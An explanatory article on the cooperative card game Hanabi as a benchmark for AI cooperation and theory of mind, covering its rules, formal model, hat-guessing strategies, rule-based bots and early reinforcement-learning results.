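# Hanabi as a test of cooperation and theory of mind in AI

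## The game and the case for it as a test of cooperation

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, in which everyone sees the other players' cards but not their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza created the game, which came out in 2010 and won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known prize for board games, in 2013. The players try to lay out five coloured sequences of cards in order, each representing a firework ("hanabi" in Japanese), and may inform each other only through a small number of restricted hints. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed the game as a test for artificial intelligence. They argued that it makes reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions central, and that programs able to reason in this way would also be better at working with people.

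### The rules, and four turns of play

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. With two or three players everyone holds five cards; with four or five players everyone holds four. The team starts with eight hint tokens (some sources say information tokens) and three lives. On each turn a player must do one of these things:

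- **Give a hint**, which costs a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points to every matching card in one teammate's hand. Picking out only one of two green cards is against the rules.
- **Discard a card**, which wins back a token. The team cannot do this while it has all eight.
- **Play a card.** If the card comes next in its colour, it joins the stack and scores a point. Otherwise it is a misplay: the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life.

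After a play or a discard, the player draws a new card. Completing a stack with its 5 also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, for the maximum of 25 points, or when the team loses its third life. Otherwise, it ends after the deck runs out and each player has taken one last turn. The rulebook from the French publisher, Cocktail Games (2016), allows a hint that touches no card ("you have no white cards"), while Bard and colleagues forbid it, which removes one possible signal.

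A players' guide, Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, works through an opening for three players with these hands:

| Player | Cards, newest first |
|---|---|
| Alice | white 1, yellow 1, blue 2, yellow 2, blue 2 |
| Barry | green 1, green 1, white 3, yellow 2, blue 1 |
| Carla | blue 1, red 4, white 4, red 3, green 3 |

Alice starts by telling Carla that her newest card is blue, which leaves seven tokens. Barry tells Alice that her two newest cards are 1s, which leaves six. Carla then plays her blue card, which turns out to be the blue 1 and starts the blue stack, and she draws a red 1. Alice plays the newer of her two 1s, which is white. After four turns the team has two points, six tokens and all its lives, and Alice holds another 1 that she can play soon.

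Carla's move needs explaining, because Alice never told her that the card was a 1. The literal content of a hint is what it states about colour or rank, including which cards it does not point to. Here that was only "this card is blue and your other four are not". Of the ten blue cards, Carla could see both 2s and one of the 1s in her partners' hands. Her card was therefore one of the other seven (two 1s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5). Only a 1 would fit, so on the literal content alone, her chance of a successful play was two in seven.

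She played it anyway, and she was right to. Alice had used a scarce token on that one card. Players on the site usually discard their oldest card first, so the newest one didn't need protecting. Alice most likely gave the hint because she wanted the card played. Reading a colour hint as "play this" is a simple convention, a shared rule for reading more into an action than its literal content. As *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) describes it, the player who gives a hint has to predict how the receiver will act on it, and the receiver has to work out what the choice of hint implies about the state of the game.

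### Why literal hints are not enough

Players do not have enough hints to name the colour and rank of every card they need, so they have to guess. The shortfall is easy to calculate for two players.

A perfect score uses 25 cards and leaves 25 surplus ones. In a two-player game, the players hold ten cards between them when the deck runs out and have one turn each, so they can play at most two of the ten. The other eight are surplus cards that can't provide useful hint tokens, which leaves 17 useful discards, each worth one token. The team also starts with eight tokens and gains four for completed stacks (the fifth stack ends the game, so its token comes too late), so it can give at most 29 hints. Board Game Arena puts the limit at 25 with three or four players and 22 with five.

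Naming both the colour and rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. Players can manage with fewer by giving hints that touch several cards and by using elimination, but Bard and colleagues conclude that the literal content of hints alone cannot identify every card the team has to play. Players can discard cards to regain hint tokens, but they risk losing cards they need. If they discard both green 2s, the green stack can never pass 1 and the team loses four points. Each 5 has only one copy, so a discarded 5 cannot be replaced.

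### The decision problem behind the game

Researchers describe Hanabi as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is a general model of a team whose members see different things, act separately and share a single reward. In the definition of Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, with the notation slightly adapted, the problem consists of

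$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, h \rangle$$

where the symbols have the following meaning.

- $I$ is the set of players and $h$ the largest number of turns.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state of Hanabi fixes every hand, the order of the remaining deck, the stacks, the discard pile, the tokens and the lives.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to player $i$. With two players there are at most 20: play or discard any of five cards, or name one of five colours or five ranks.
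- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the players' joint action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the shared reward, in Hanabi a point for each card that fits.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations player $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities. A Hanabi player observes everything in the state except their own hand and the order of the deck.

A policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that says what player $i$ does after every possible history of observations. The team looks for the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ with the highest expected total reward:

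$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Some deterministic joint policy always reaches this maximum when the number of turns is finite, according to *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019). A team that can agree on its policy beforehand therefore never needs to randomise, unlike a poker player, whose opponents would otherwise learn to predict the bets.

The model does not mark hints as messages, so a hint's meaning depends entirely on the players' policies, which determine when Alice would give it and what Carla would do in reply. If Alice also used blue hints to protect a blue 5, Carla could no longer take them as an instruction to play. Bard and colleagues point out that this dependence is a problem for standard learning methods, which explore by changing one action at a time. A new hint will look worthless if the partner does not yet understand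 it, even when the full convention would work better than the team's current one.

### Why partners cannot mix their equilibria

Game theorists call a set of policies a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing their own policy while the rest stay the same. Most of the famous successes of game-playing programs came in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in those games it does not matter which equilibrium a program finds. Murhekar and Sharma (2023), in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision*, give a short proof. Let $f(x, y)$ be what the first player wins from the second, so that the first wants it large and the second wants it small. Suppose $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria. Since nobody gains by leaving the first one,

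$$f(x_2, y_1) \le f(x_1, y_1) \le f(x_1, y_2),$$

and since nobody gains by leaving the second,

$$f(x_1, y_2) \le f(x_2, y_2) \le f(x_2, y_1).$$

Together, the two chains end where they began, so all four values are equal, and the mixed pairs $(x_1, y_2)$ and $(x_2, y_1)$ are also equilibria. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) sets out the minimax theorem, which shows that each side has a strategy that secures the value of the game whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent is a stranger. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random with equal odds. A program can work out such a strategy on its own.

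The argument fails when both players want $f$ to be large. The equilibria then only limit how well the mixed pairs can do. Neither $f(x_2, y_1)$ nor $f(x_1, y_2)$ can exceed $f(x_1, y_1)$ or $f(x_2, y_2)$, but both could be zero. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and both get a point if they choose the same one. "Both pull lever 3" and "both pull lever 7" are perfect equilibria, but a player from the first pair would score nothing with a player from the second. Strangers who can't agree on a lever beforehand, and have nothing to tell the levers apart, can only choose at random, for an expected 0.1 points.

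Hanabi allows an enormous number of conventions. One team might use a yellow hint to mean "play your fifth card", while another might use it to mean "discard your oldest". Both could score well, but their scores would fall if they swapped members. Some equilibria are also bad. If no player tries to inform the others and no player listens, nobody gains by being the only one to start doing either, so a team can get stuck in that equilibrium.

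### The argument of the 2019 proposal

Bard and colleagues argued for Hanabi by comparing it with games that programs had already mastered. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Poker hides information, as Hanabi does, but the players are opponents, and the two-player version falls under the guarantee above. Hanabi combines hidden information with a common goal, so the value of a policy depends on who the other players are. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a benchmark for language models, gives a similar reason for using the game. It contrasts Hanabi with poker and with Werewolf, a party game of concealed roles, because deception in those games gets mixed up with the reasoning the researchers want to measure.

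In earlier research on how artificial agents learn to communicate, the agents often had a channel for "cheap talk", messages that use no resources and have no direct effect on the task. Hanabi has no such channel. A hint uses up a token and a turn, must be true, and can refer only to cards the recipient actually holds. Everyone sees every play and discard, so these also carry information, whether or not the player intended it. Bard and colleagues liken this to bidding in bridge, where partners also have to signal through moves that count in the game.

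The most ambitious premise of "The Hanabi Challenge" concerns theory of mind, which means explaining and predicting what others do by attributing beliefs and intentions to them. The paper gives the example of a driver who comes up behind a line of stopped cars and concludes that an unseen pedestrian must be crossing. It describes the same kind of inference in Hanabi. Beginners point out playable cards in their first game, knowing that the holder cannot see them, and confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified. Experienced players write guides to their conventions and justify them by what each player must be thinking. The most striking example is the finesse, a move that gets two cards played for one hint.

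This evidence is suggestive, but it is informal observation of people, and Bard and colleagues themselves call the role of theory of mind hard to quantify. It also does not show that a program must think about other players' minds to score well, though people learn the game that way. Two copies of the same program share a policy from the start, so each can decode the other's hints without attributing intentions to its partner. It is much more plausible that a program needs theory of mind to play with strangers, with whom it has no shared policy, so the proposal treats the two situations as separate challenges.

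### The Hanabi Learning Environment

To give researchers a common version of the game, the group released the Hanabi Learning Environment, open-source software in Python and C++. An agent receives a string of bits that describes what it can observe, and it returns a number that stands for an action. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, by Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), gives the string's length as 658 bits in the two-player game. A turn takes about a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so even learning methods that need a huge number of games are practical. The package also includes tiny versions of the game for finding bugs, including one with two colours, two cards per hand, three hint tokens and a single life. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code as archived and last updated in February 2023. Researchers still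 regularly use the game as a test, and *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, includes the two-player version.

By default, the software tracks everything past hints have revealed about each card, so the test does not measure how well players remember hints. If a hint marks the first card as red, the record also shows that the others are not. Players at a real table have to remember all of this themselves. Bard and colleagues left the memory task out because people tend to find it a dull distraction, but they offer a reduced observation for anyone who wants to study memory. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, describes how the website hanab.live also records all card knowledge automatically for human players, and preferred the game that way.

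The record covers only the literal content of hints, though. A program in Carla's seat would see "newest card: blue" in its observation on every later turn, but not that Alice chose that hint at a moment when better-looking ones were available. According to Canaan and colleagues, the observation includes no actions before the last one, so an agent needs its own memory to use the implied meaning several turns later.

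### Two challenges

The first challenge is self-play, in which an agent trains and plays with copies of itself. It corresponds to a human team that has settled its conventions in advance. The proposal sets two training regimes:

- In the **sample-limited regime**, an agent may experience at most 100 million turns.
- In the **unlimited regime**, there is no cap on experience or computing power.

Even the limited regime allows far more play than a person could manage. Bellemare, a co-author of the proposal, assumes in the launch post *A Cooperative Benchmark* that a casual player takes about 30 seconds per move. At that pace, 100 million turns would take 95 years without a break. For each number of players, researchers should publish the learning curves of all their training runs. For the best run, they should also report the mean score over at least 1,000 games, the spread of scores and the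 share of perfect games.

The second challenge is ad hoc teamwork, which means playing well with unknown partners without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. The tester keeps a pool of agents that the candidate has never met. The pool should contain clearly different styles of play, and it can mix agents that learned through self-play with agents that follow handwritten rules. Before each trial, the candidate gets ten sample games in which its future partner plays with copies of itself. The candidate then plays one game with that partner, after which the tester wipes the candidate's memory. Each pairing needs at least 1,000 trials, with at least 100 different sets of sample games. In games with three or more players, copies of one pool agent fill all the other seats, so that a failure cannot come from two different pool agents misunderstanding each other.

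Bard and colleagues considered harder versions, including one with no sample games. They chose this version because it lets the candidate see how its partner behaves in a successful partnership, which emphasises recognising intent. Their own experiments did not really test it, because neither of the learning agents they paired with unfamiliar partners could use the sample games.

Later research added the term cross-play, which overlaps with ad hoc teamwork and means testing an agent with partners it did not train with. The partners can come from separate training runs of the same method or from different methods. In the notation above, self-play measures $J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^A)$, where both policies come from run $A$, and cross-play measures $J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B)$, where the second comes from run $B$. Bellemare reports that agents with more than 23 points in self-play averaged two or three in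 new teams.

Zero-shot coordination, which Hu and colleagues set out in 2020, is a narrower goal than ad hoc teamwork. Developers may agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces, and their separately trained agents must coordinate the first time they meet. An ad hoc player may have to cope with any partner, but it can usually learn by watching that partner play. Agents in zero-shot coordination have no time to adapt, but they can rely on their partners having trained for the same situation. A good result on this test is therefore weaker evidence of how well an agent would play with people, who have not trained with the shared method.

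### Two ways of counting a lost game

Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies score lost games the same way. Under strict scoring, a team that loses all three lives gets 0. Bard and colleagues adopted this method, which follows the published rules. Under partial scoring, which Canaan and colleagues call lenient, the team keeps the points it had when it lost its last life. Much of the research before 2019 used partial scoring, as did the Hanabi competition at a 2018 conference on computational intelligence in games. Papers still describe scoring differently. VS-Bench gives 0 for a lost game, while LLM-Hanabi defines the score simply as the sum of the highest cards on the five stacks.

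The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. A cautious team might finish every game with 14 points, while a bold one scores 20 in six games out of ten and loses its last life after scoring 15 in the other four. The bold team averages 18 with partial scoring but only 12 with strict scoring, below the cautious team's 14. Bard and colleagues expected the rule to matter little in self-play, where partners do not misread each other. It made a considerable difference in their ad hoc experiments, because strangers who misunderstand a hint tend to misplay, and three misplays end the game.

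## Hand-written strategies and proved limits

No strategy can win every deal of Hanabi. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, de Silva and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a deck with all fifteen 1s at the bottom. When someone draws the first of them, only 14 cards remain, so even a team of five can make at most 19 of the 25 plays it needs. Van den Bergh's thesis, *Hanabi, a Cooperative Game of Fireworks* (2015), compares this with Klondike solitaire, in which some shuffles also cannot be won. The best possible average score is therefore below 25, though Cox and colleagues left open how far below.

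### How hard the game is in general

Deciding whether a given deck allows a perfect score is hard even when the player can see every card. *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (Baffier, Chiu and colleagues, 2016) simplifies the game to a form of solitaire without hints or tokens. A single player knows the order of the whole deck. As each card comes up, the player plays it, discards it for good or stores it, with room for only $h$ stored cards. The deck has $c$ colours, ranks from 1 to $n$ and at most $r$ copies of any card. The problem is to decide whether the player can complete every colour.

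Baffier and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete whenever $h$ and $r$ are both at least 2, and also when there is room for only one card but there can be three copies. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic puzzle, into a deck of cards. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". Each variable becomes two colours, one for true and one for false. Early in the deck, the 2s of both colours come up before either 1, when the player has room for only one card. The player has to discard one of the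 2s, so only one of the two colours can advance to 5, and that choice represents the variable's value. Later stretches of the deck represent the clauses. If at least one of a clause's three colours is ahead, every colour can move up another five cards. Otherwise, one of them gets stuck. The player can complete all the colours exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This theorem is about how the difficulty grows as the deck gets larger. It does not show that the 50-card game is hard, since a computer could in principle settle any question about a fixed deck by trying everything, in an amount of time that never grows. Baffier and colleagues also give a method for a deck of $N$ cards whose running time is

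$$O\left(N (h^2 + hc)\, c^h\, n^{h+c-1}\right),$$

which is polynomial as long as $h$ and $c$ stay fixed. With the real deck and room for four stored cards, the table behind this method has roughly 20 million entries for each card drawn, which an ordinary computer can handle.

Players who can see their own cards do very well without any such calculation. Cox and colleagues simulated a million five-player games in which everyone looked at their own hand and followed a short list of priorities. These teams averaged 24.87 points and had a perfect score in 91% of games. Baffier and colleagues are right that generalised Hanabi is difficult even apart from the exchange of information. In the ordinary five-player game, however, that difficulty lowers the average score by little more than a tenth of a point, so nearly all the challenge comes from the hidden cards.

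The solitaire result leaves out hidden cards, and the problem with hidden cards belongs to a harder class. Between them, the players can see the whole state of the game except the order of the deck. Bard and colleagues therefore describe Hanabi as a decentralised Markov decision process, the special case of a Dec-POMDP in which the team's combined observations fix the state. They cite the proof by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman that solving such problems in general takes exponential time even if P = NP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. Like the solitaire result, this one concerns the worst case. It does not prove that Hanabi is among the hardest problems in the class, and an excellent strategy could still exist even if nobody can prove it is the best.

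Even describing what the players know can take a lot of computation. *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi* (Perrotin, 2025) gives an example with five players in which the first holds two of the 5s and the second holds the other three. The remaining three players know that no other card is a 5, and each knows that the other two know it. The first two players do not share this knowledge. Dynamic epistemic logic, the standard tool for such cases, has to represent every situation a player considers possible, every situation that player thinks others might consider possible, and so on. Perrotin uses a more limited logic, in which a player can know whether a card is red but cannot directly know that it is "red or blue". A separate reasoning step recovers most of what this loses. Two levels of knowledge about knowledge are then enough for Hanabi, and checking whether a statement can be true is NP-complete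 instead of doubly exponential. The system gives hints only their literal meaning, so it does not cover what a convention adds to them.

*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Poot and colleagues, 2022) proved that the longest possible game lasts 89 turns and the longest perfect game 71, correcting an earlier figure of 65. Both limits come from the two-player game. The 71 turns consist of 25 plays, 17 useful discards and 29 hints.

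### The hat-guessing code

The strongest hand-written strategies come from a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat, chosen at random, and can see every hat but their own. They agree on a plan, then take turns guessing their own colours aloud. The first person has no information about their own hat, so they say "blue" if the other four are wearing an odd number of blue hats and "red" if the number is even. Each of those four then counts the blue hats on the other three in that group and works out their own colour. Four people are always right and the first is right half the time, for an average of 4.5 correct guesses.

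Cox and colleagues adapted this to five-player Hanabi, where each player holds four cards. Each hand gets a number from 0 to 7, which replaces the hat colour and stands for a recommended move. Each number also stands for one of eight kinds of hint, with partners counted clockwise from the player giving the hint.

| Number | As a recommendation | As a hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Play card 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Any rank hint to partner 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
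| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Discard card 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Any colour hint to partner 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

A hint then works as follows.

1. Alice looks at each partner's hand and finds its recommended move with a fixed list of priorities that everyone knows. A playable 5 comes first, followed by the playable card of the lowest rank. If nothing is playable, the list recommends discarding a card that the team has already played a copy of. After that comes the highest card that is not the last of its kind and, if all else fails, card 1.
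2. She adds up the four numbers, divides by 8 and keeps the remainder.
3. She gives the kind of hint that stands for the remainder. This is always possible, because every hand contains some colour and some rank.
4. Each partner works out the numbers of the three other partners, whose hands they can see, and subtracts these from Alice's number. What is left, again modulo 8, is their own recommendation.

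In symbols, if the partners' numbers are $a_1, \dots, a_4$, Alice sends $s$ and partner $i$ recovers $a_i$:

$$s = (a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4) \bmod 8, \qquad a_i = \Big(s - \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\Big) \bmod 8.$$

Suppose the four partners, in order, are Barry, Carla, Dev and Ella, and their numbers are 2, 5, 0 and 6. The sum is 13, which leaves a remainder of 5, so Alice gives Carla a colour hint. The partners then calculate:

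| Partner | Sum of the three numbers they see | Own number | Recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | 5 + 0 + 6 = 11 | 5 − 11 = −6, or 2 modulo 8 | Play card 3 |
| Carla | 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 | 5 − 8 = −3, or 5 modulo 8 | Discard card 2 |
| Dev | 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 | 5 − 13 = −8, or 0 modulo 8 | Play card 1 |
| Ella | 2 + 5 + 0 = 7 | 5 − 7 = −2, or 6 modulo 8 | Discard card 3 |

One token has given four people a move each. This works because every partner already knows three of the four numbers and can use the total to work out the fourth, which is different for each of them. The strategy ignores the literal content of the hint. Carla learns which of her cards are, say, blue, but Alice could just as well have named another colour in Carla's hand.

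Barry is next and plays his third card. Carla's number means she should discard, but the strategy puts hinting ahead of discarding, so if the team has a token left she gives a new hint and everyone else gets a new number. A recommendation can go out of date. If Alice tells two partners to play their red 2s, the second will misplay. To limit the damage, players follow a "play" recommendation only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one person has and the team has made fewer than two mistakes. In the simulations, teams often misplayed twice but never a third time. They averaged 23.00 points, with a perfect score in 16% of games.

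### Recommending moves or identifying cards

In Cox and colleagues' second strategy, hints use the same arithmetic to tell players what they are holding, and players choose their own moves. For every card, the players keep a table of the colours and ranks it could still have, based only on information that everyone knows everyone has. Each hint concerns one card in each partner's hand, the one that seems most likely to be playable. The players divide that card's remaining possibilities into eight groups, and the number that the partner recovers identifies the correct group.

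The division puts all the identities that are no longer useful into one group, since players don't need to tell them apart. As many groups as possible contain a single identity, so one hint is often enough. No other group has more than eight members, so a second hint is always enough. For example, if a card has 16 possible identities, including three 1s that the team no longer needs, the three 1s form one group, six other identities get a group each, and the remaining seven form the eighth group.

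This information strategy averaged 24.68 points, within 0.2 points of the cheating teams. It got a perfect score in 76% of games and never misplayed a card, but it requires a lot of bookkeeping. Cox and colleagues thought that people could learn the recommendation strategy with a little practice, but that the information strategy was not easy to carry out at the table.

More players make each hint token more useful. A hint informs every partner at once, and more codes are available because the choice of whom to address is part of the message. With two kinds of hint per partner, a team of five has eight codes, a team of four has six and a team of three has four. With two players there are only two codes and one partner to inform, who has nobody else's number to subtract.

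Jeff Wu, who wrote the program WTFWThat, found a way to signal more codes with the same hints. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (O'Dwyer, 2018) explains that Wu distinguishes at least three kinds of hint per partner: a colour hint that touches the leftmost card, a rank hint that touches it, and a hint that misses it. When everyone knows that the hand contains another colour and another rank, the last kind splits into two. A player in a team of four therefore has nine to twelve codes to choose from, compared with six in the simpler scheme.

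Wu's program uses these codes to answer questions about each hand. If a player has no card already known to be playable, the first questions are about which cards are playable. The rest are about a card's identity, with the possibilities divided into groups as before. All the players can work out which questions apply to whom, because the choice depends only on public information. WTFWThat works with any number of players, but with two it has three or four codes to send to a single partner, and its average score falls from above 24 to 19.45.

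Bouzy (2017) took the idea further by allowing hints that name a colour or rank the partner does not hold. A player can then give any of ten hints to each partner, which makes 30 codes with four players and 40 with five. The game has only 25 different cards, so one hint can tell every partner exactly what one of their cards is. Three players have only 20 codes, which is too few for this. In 10,000 games for each team size, Bouzy's information strategy averaged 24.7 points with five players and 24.6 with four, but 18.9 with three and 6.7 with two. Recommending moves worked much better for small teams, averaging 23.8 with three players and 17.8 with two.

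Bouzy then added a one-step search. Before each move, the program tries every possible move, fills in the hidden cards in many plausible ways and uses the basic strategy to estimate how each game would continue. It picks the move with the best average result. In five-player games, this raised the information strategy's average score to 24.92 and its share of perfect games from 81% to 92%. The 92% figure comes from only 100 games, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 85% to 96%. The program WTFWThat played 91.5% of its five-player games perfectly without search, under rules that forbid empty hints. Other researchers later improved it by adding search.

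### Bots with human-style rules

Most hand-written programs use rules that a person might state, such as playing a safe card, pointing out a useful card, or discarding the oldest one. Two of Bouzy's simpler players show how much a single convention helps. The "certainty" player plays or discards a card only when hints have revealed both its colour and its rank. The "confidence" player assumes that a hinted card is playable unless proven otherwise.

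| Bouzy's player | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 11.1 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Confidence | 15.8 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 19.2 |

The assumption adds between four and five points at every team size. Essentially the same assumption led Carla to play her blue card in the opening from Board Game Arena.

Other programs follow longer lists of rules and work down them until one applies. The best-known list comes from van den Bergh, Kosters and Spieksma, in *Aspects of the Cooperative Card Game Hanabi*, who tuned it by simulating games. Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, give the rules as they rebuilt them:

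1. Play the card most likely to fit if its chance is at least 60% and the team has more than one life. On the last life, play only a card that is certain to fit.
2. Discard a card that is certainly useless.
3. Give a hint about a useful card, otherwise about a useless one, otherwise whichever hint reveals the most.
4. If no hint is possible, discard the card most likely to be useless.

The rebuilt version averaged 16.95 points over 10,000 three-player games with copies of itself, compared with the 15.4 the original team reported.

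Walton-Rivers and colleagues also wrote new agents. IGGI plays only cards that are certain to fit, gives hints about useful cards and otherwise discards, starting with cards it knows are useless and then the oldest. It differs from an earlier agent, Cautious, only in discarding the oldest card instead of a random one, which makes it easier for a partner to predict. Piers adds calculated risks. It plays a card with a 60% chance of fitting if the team can lose a life without ending the game, and once the deck is empty it plays the card most likely to fit, whatever the odds. When hint tokens run low, it tells partners which cards they can safely discard. A third agent, Flawed, gives random hints and plays any card with at least a 25% chance of fitting.

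All of these agents calculate their chances from the literal content of hints. Carla's blue card had a two in seven chance, or about 29%, so van den Bergh's rules, IGGI and Piers would all have left it in her hand. Flawed would have played it, but only because it is reckless. (Osawa and, later, Eger and colleagues wrote agents that also consider why a partner chose a particular hint.)

The main scores in that study, 11.18 for Piers and 10.96 for IGGI, cannot be compared with the averages of 20 or more that other programs reached by playing with copies of themselves (self-play). In this study, each agent took one seat in a team, and copies of a second agent took all the others. The second agents included Flawed and one that moved at random. The study also used partial scoring.

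O'Dwyer's SmartBot is much stronger because it tracks what is publicly known about every hand as well as what it can see for itself. The difference matters when a player knows more than the others realise. Suppose a hint tells Barry that he has a 5, and he can see the other four 5s in his partners' hands. He can work out its colour, but a partner who doesn't know that she holds one of those 5s can't tell that he has done so, and may waste a hint on telling him. SmartBot prioritises playing or discarding such cards before this happens. However, its inferences depend on every partner following SmartBot's own rules. With a partner who doesn't, it can conclude that a card in its hand has no possible identity.

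FireFlower, by David Wu, combines human-style conventions with a two-step search. For each possible move, the program estimates the likelihood of various responses from its partner. It then scores the resulting positions by the state of the game and by what the players would believe about their cards. For example, a position scores higher if a card that the partner has reason to think is playable really is playable. Wu chose conventions that might also suit human partners instead of hat codes, and designed the program to maximise its win rate rather than its average score.

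### Scores in self-play

Bard and colleagues compared the best of these programs in self-play, with strict scoring. Each entry gives the average score, followed by the share of perfect games. HatBot is their name for the recommendation strategy of Cox and colleagues, which exists only for five players. They have no five-player result for FireFlower.

| Program | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
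|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |
| FireFlower | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | – |
| HatBot | – | – | – | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 (0.3%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |

With two players, WTFWThat is the weakest of the three programs tested, but with four it is by far the strongest. SmartBot shows the opposite pattern. With five players, SmartBot plays a perfect game about once in 23,000 attempts, while WTFWThat does so in nine games out of ten. WTFWThat's five-player results are about as good as those of Cox and colleagues' cheating teams, whose players could see their own cards.

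A strategy can have a higher average score than another but fewer perfect games. With three players, SmartBot averages two points more than FireFlower, but FireFlower gets a perfect score almost three times as often. FireFlower probably also loses more games, each of which counts as zero. SmartBot has a setting that lets it risk lives on uncertain plays. This gives it more perfect games but a lower average, except with two players, where it improves both. Bard and colleagues therefore turned the setting on only for two-player games.

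### What a code agreed in advance can achieve

The hat-guessing programs confirm that players who share a policy can come close to a perfect score without attributing intentions to each other. When Alice gives a hint, HatBot's players decode it with a formula they all had before the game began, so they don't need to infer why she gave it. Using the formula requires a kind of perspective-taking, since each player has to work out what Alice can see, and the information strategy also tracks what everyone knows. But both calculations assume that the other players are known and follow a known rule.

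The strategy depends on every player knowing the code. Suppose Alice, in the example above, has never heard of it and gives Barry an ordinary, helpful hint by telling him which of his cards are 1s. The others read a rank hint to the first partner as 0, but the correct number was 5, so all their results are off by the same amount. Barry discards his second card when he should have played his third, and Carla concludes that she should play her first card when she should have discarded her second. Dev and Ella get wrong instructions too.

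Walton-Rivers and colleagues built an agent that predicts its partners' moves by running copies of their programs. To run a copy of a hat-guessing partner, the agent would have to supply every hand except that partner's, including its own, which it cannot see, so they left hat-guessing out of their tests.

People can also learn arbitrary codes like these, provided that they agree on them first. *Hat with finesses (for 4p+)*, a guide for expert players, builds on a system of hat-style conventions called Reactor. In a three-player game, certain colour hints in Reactor call for one play and one discard, while the corresponding rank hints call for two plays.

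In their 2019 proposal, Bard and colleagues took the success of these programs to mean that a high self-play score is poor evidence of theory of mind. They included the hat-guessing programs in their comparison as a lower bound on the best possible play rather than a guide to human ability. To address the problem, they proposed the ad hoc challenge, in which a candidate that has only a private code should fail, however well it plays with its own copies.

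Bard and colleagues had little direct evidence of this for hand-written programs. In an early trial, they paired SmartBot with agents that had learned the game through self-play. SmartBot crashed in every game because its partners made moves that its rules treated as impossible, and simple fixes only brought the score to zero. They then assumed, without further tests, that other combinations would do as badly. SmartBot's rules are much closer to human play than a hat code is, so the trial suggests that even human-style conventions are not enough if a program cannot cope with a partner who breaks them.

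## Learning through self-play

A reinforcement learning agent receives no advice on strategy. It starts by moving more or less at random, earns a reward for each point, and gradually learns to favour the moves that led to more reward. Bard and colleagues trained two established reinforcement learning methods through self-play for their 2019 proposal, but neither matched the best hand-written program at any team size. Learned agents soon outscored the hand-written programs in the two-player game, but the hat-guessing codes were much harder to beat in games with larger teams.

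### The 2019 baselines

Rainbow came from research on Atari video games. It is a form of Q-learning, so it estimates the total reward each possible move will lead to and picks the move with the highest estimate. Bard and colleagues trained it for the 100 million turns allowed in the sample-limited regime, which took about seven days on one graphics processor. It had no memory of earlier turns apart from the last action.

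ACHA (Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent) trains an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which predicts the score. When a game goes better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat its moves. ACHA's neural network is recurrent, so it carries information from one turn to the next. Bard and colleagues trained 30 to 50 of these agents at a time and tuned their settings by a kind of evolution. Each agent played 20 billion turns, which would take people 19,000 years at 30 seconds a move. They estimated that the training took 100 years of processor time, though they thought this was probably too high.

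These are the results of the best runs under strict scoring, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Agent | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 (2.5%) | 18.71 (0.2%) | 18.00 (0%) | 15.26 (0%) |
| ACHA | 22.73 (15.1%) | 20.24 (1.1%) | 21.57 (2.4%) | 16.80 (0%) |

ACHA came within 0.3 points of SmartBot, the best hand-written program for two-player games, but with five players it scored more than three points below the weakest hand-written program in the comparison.

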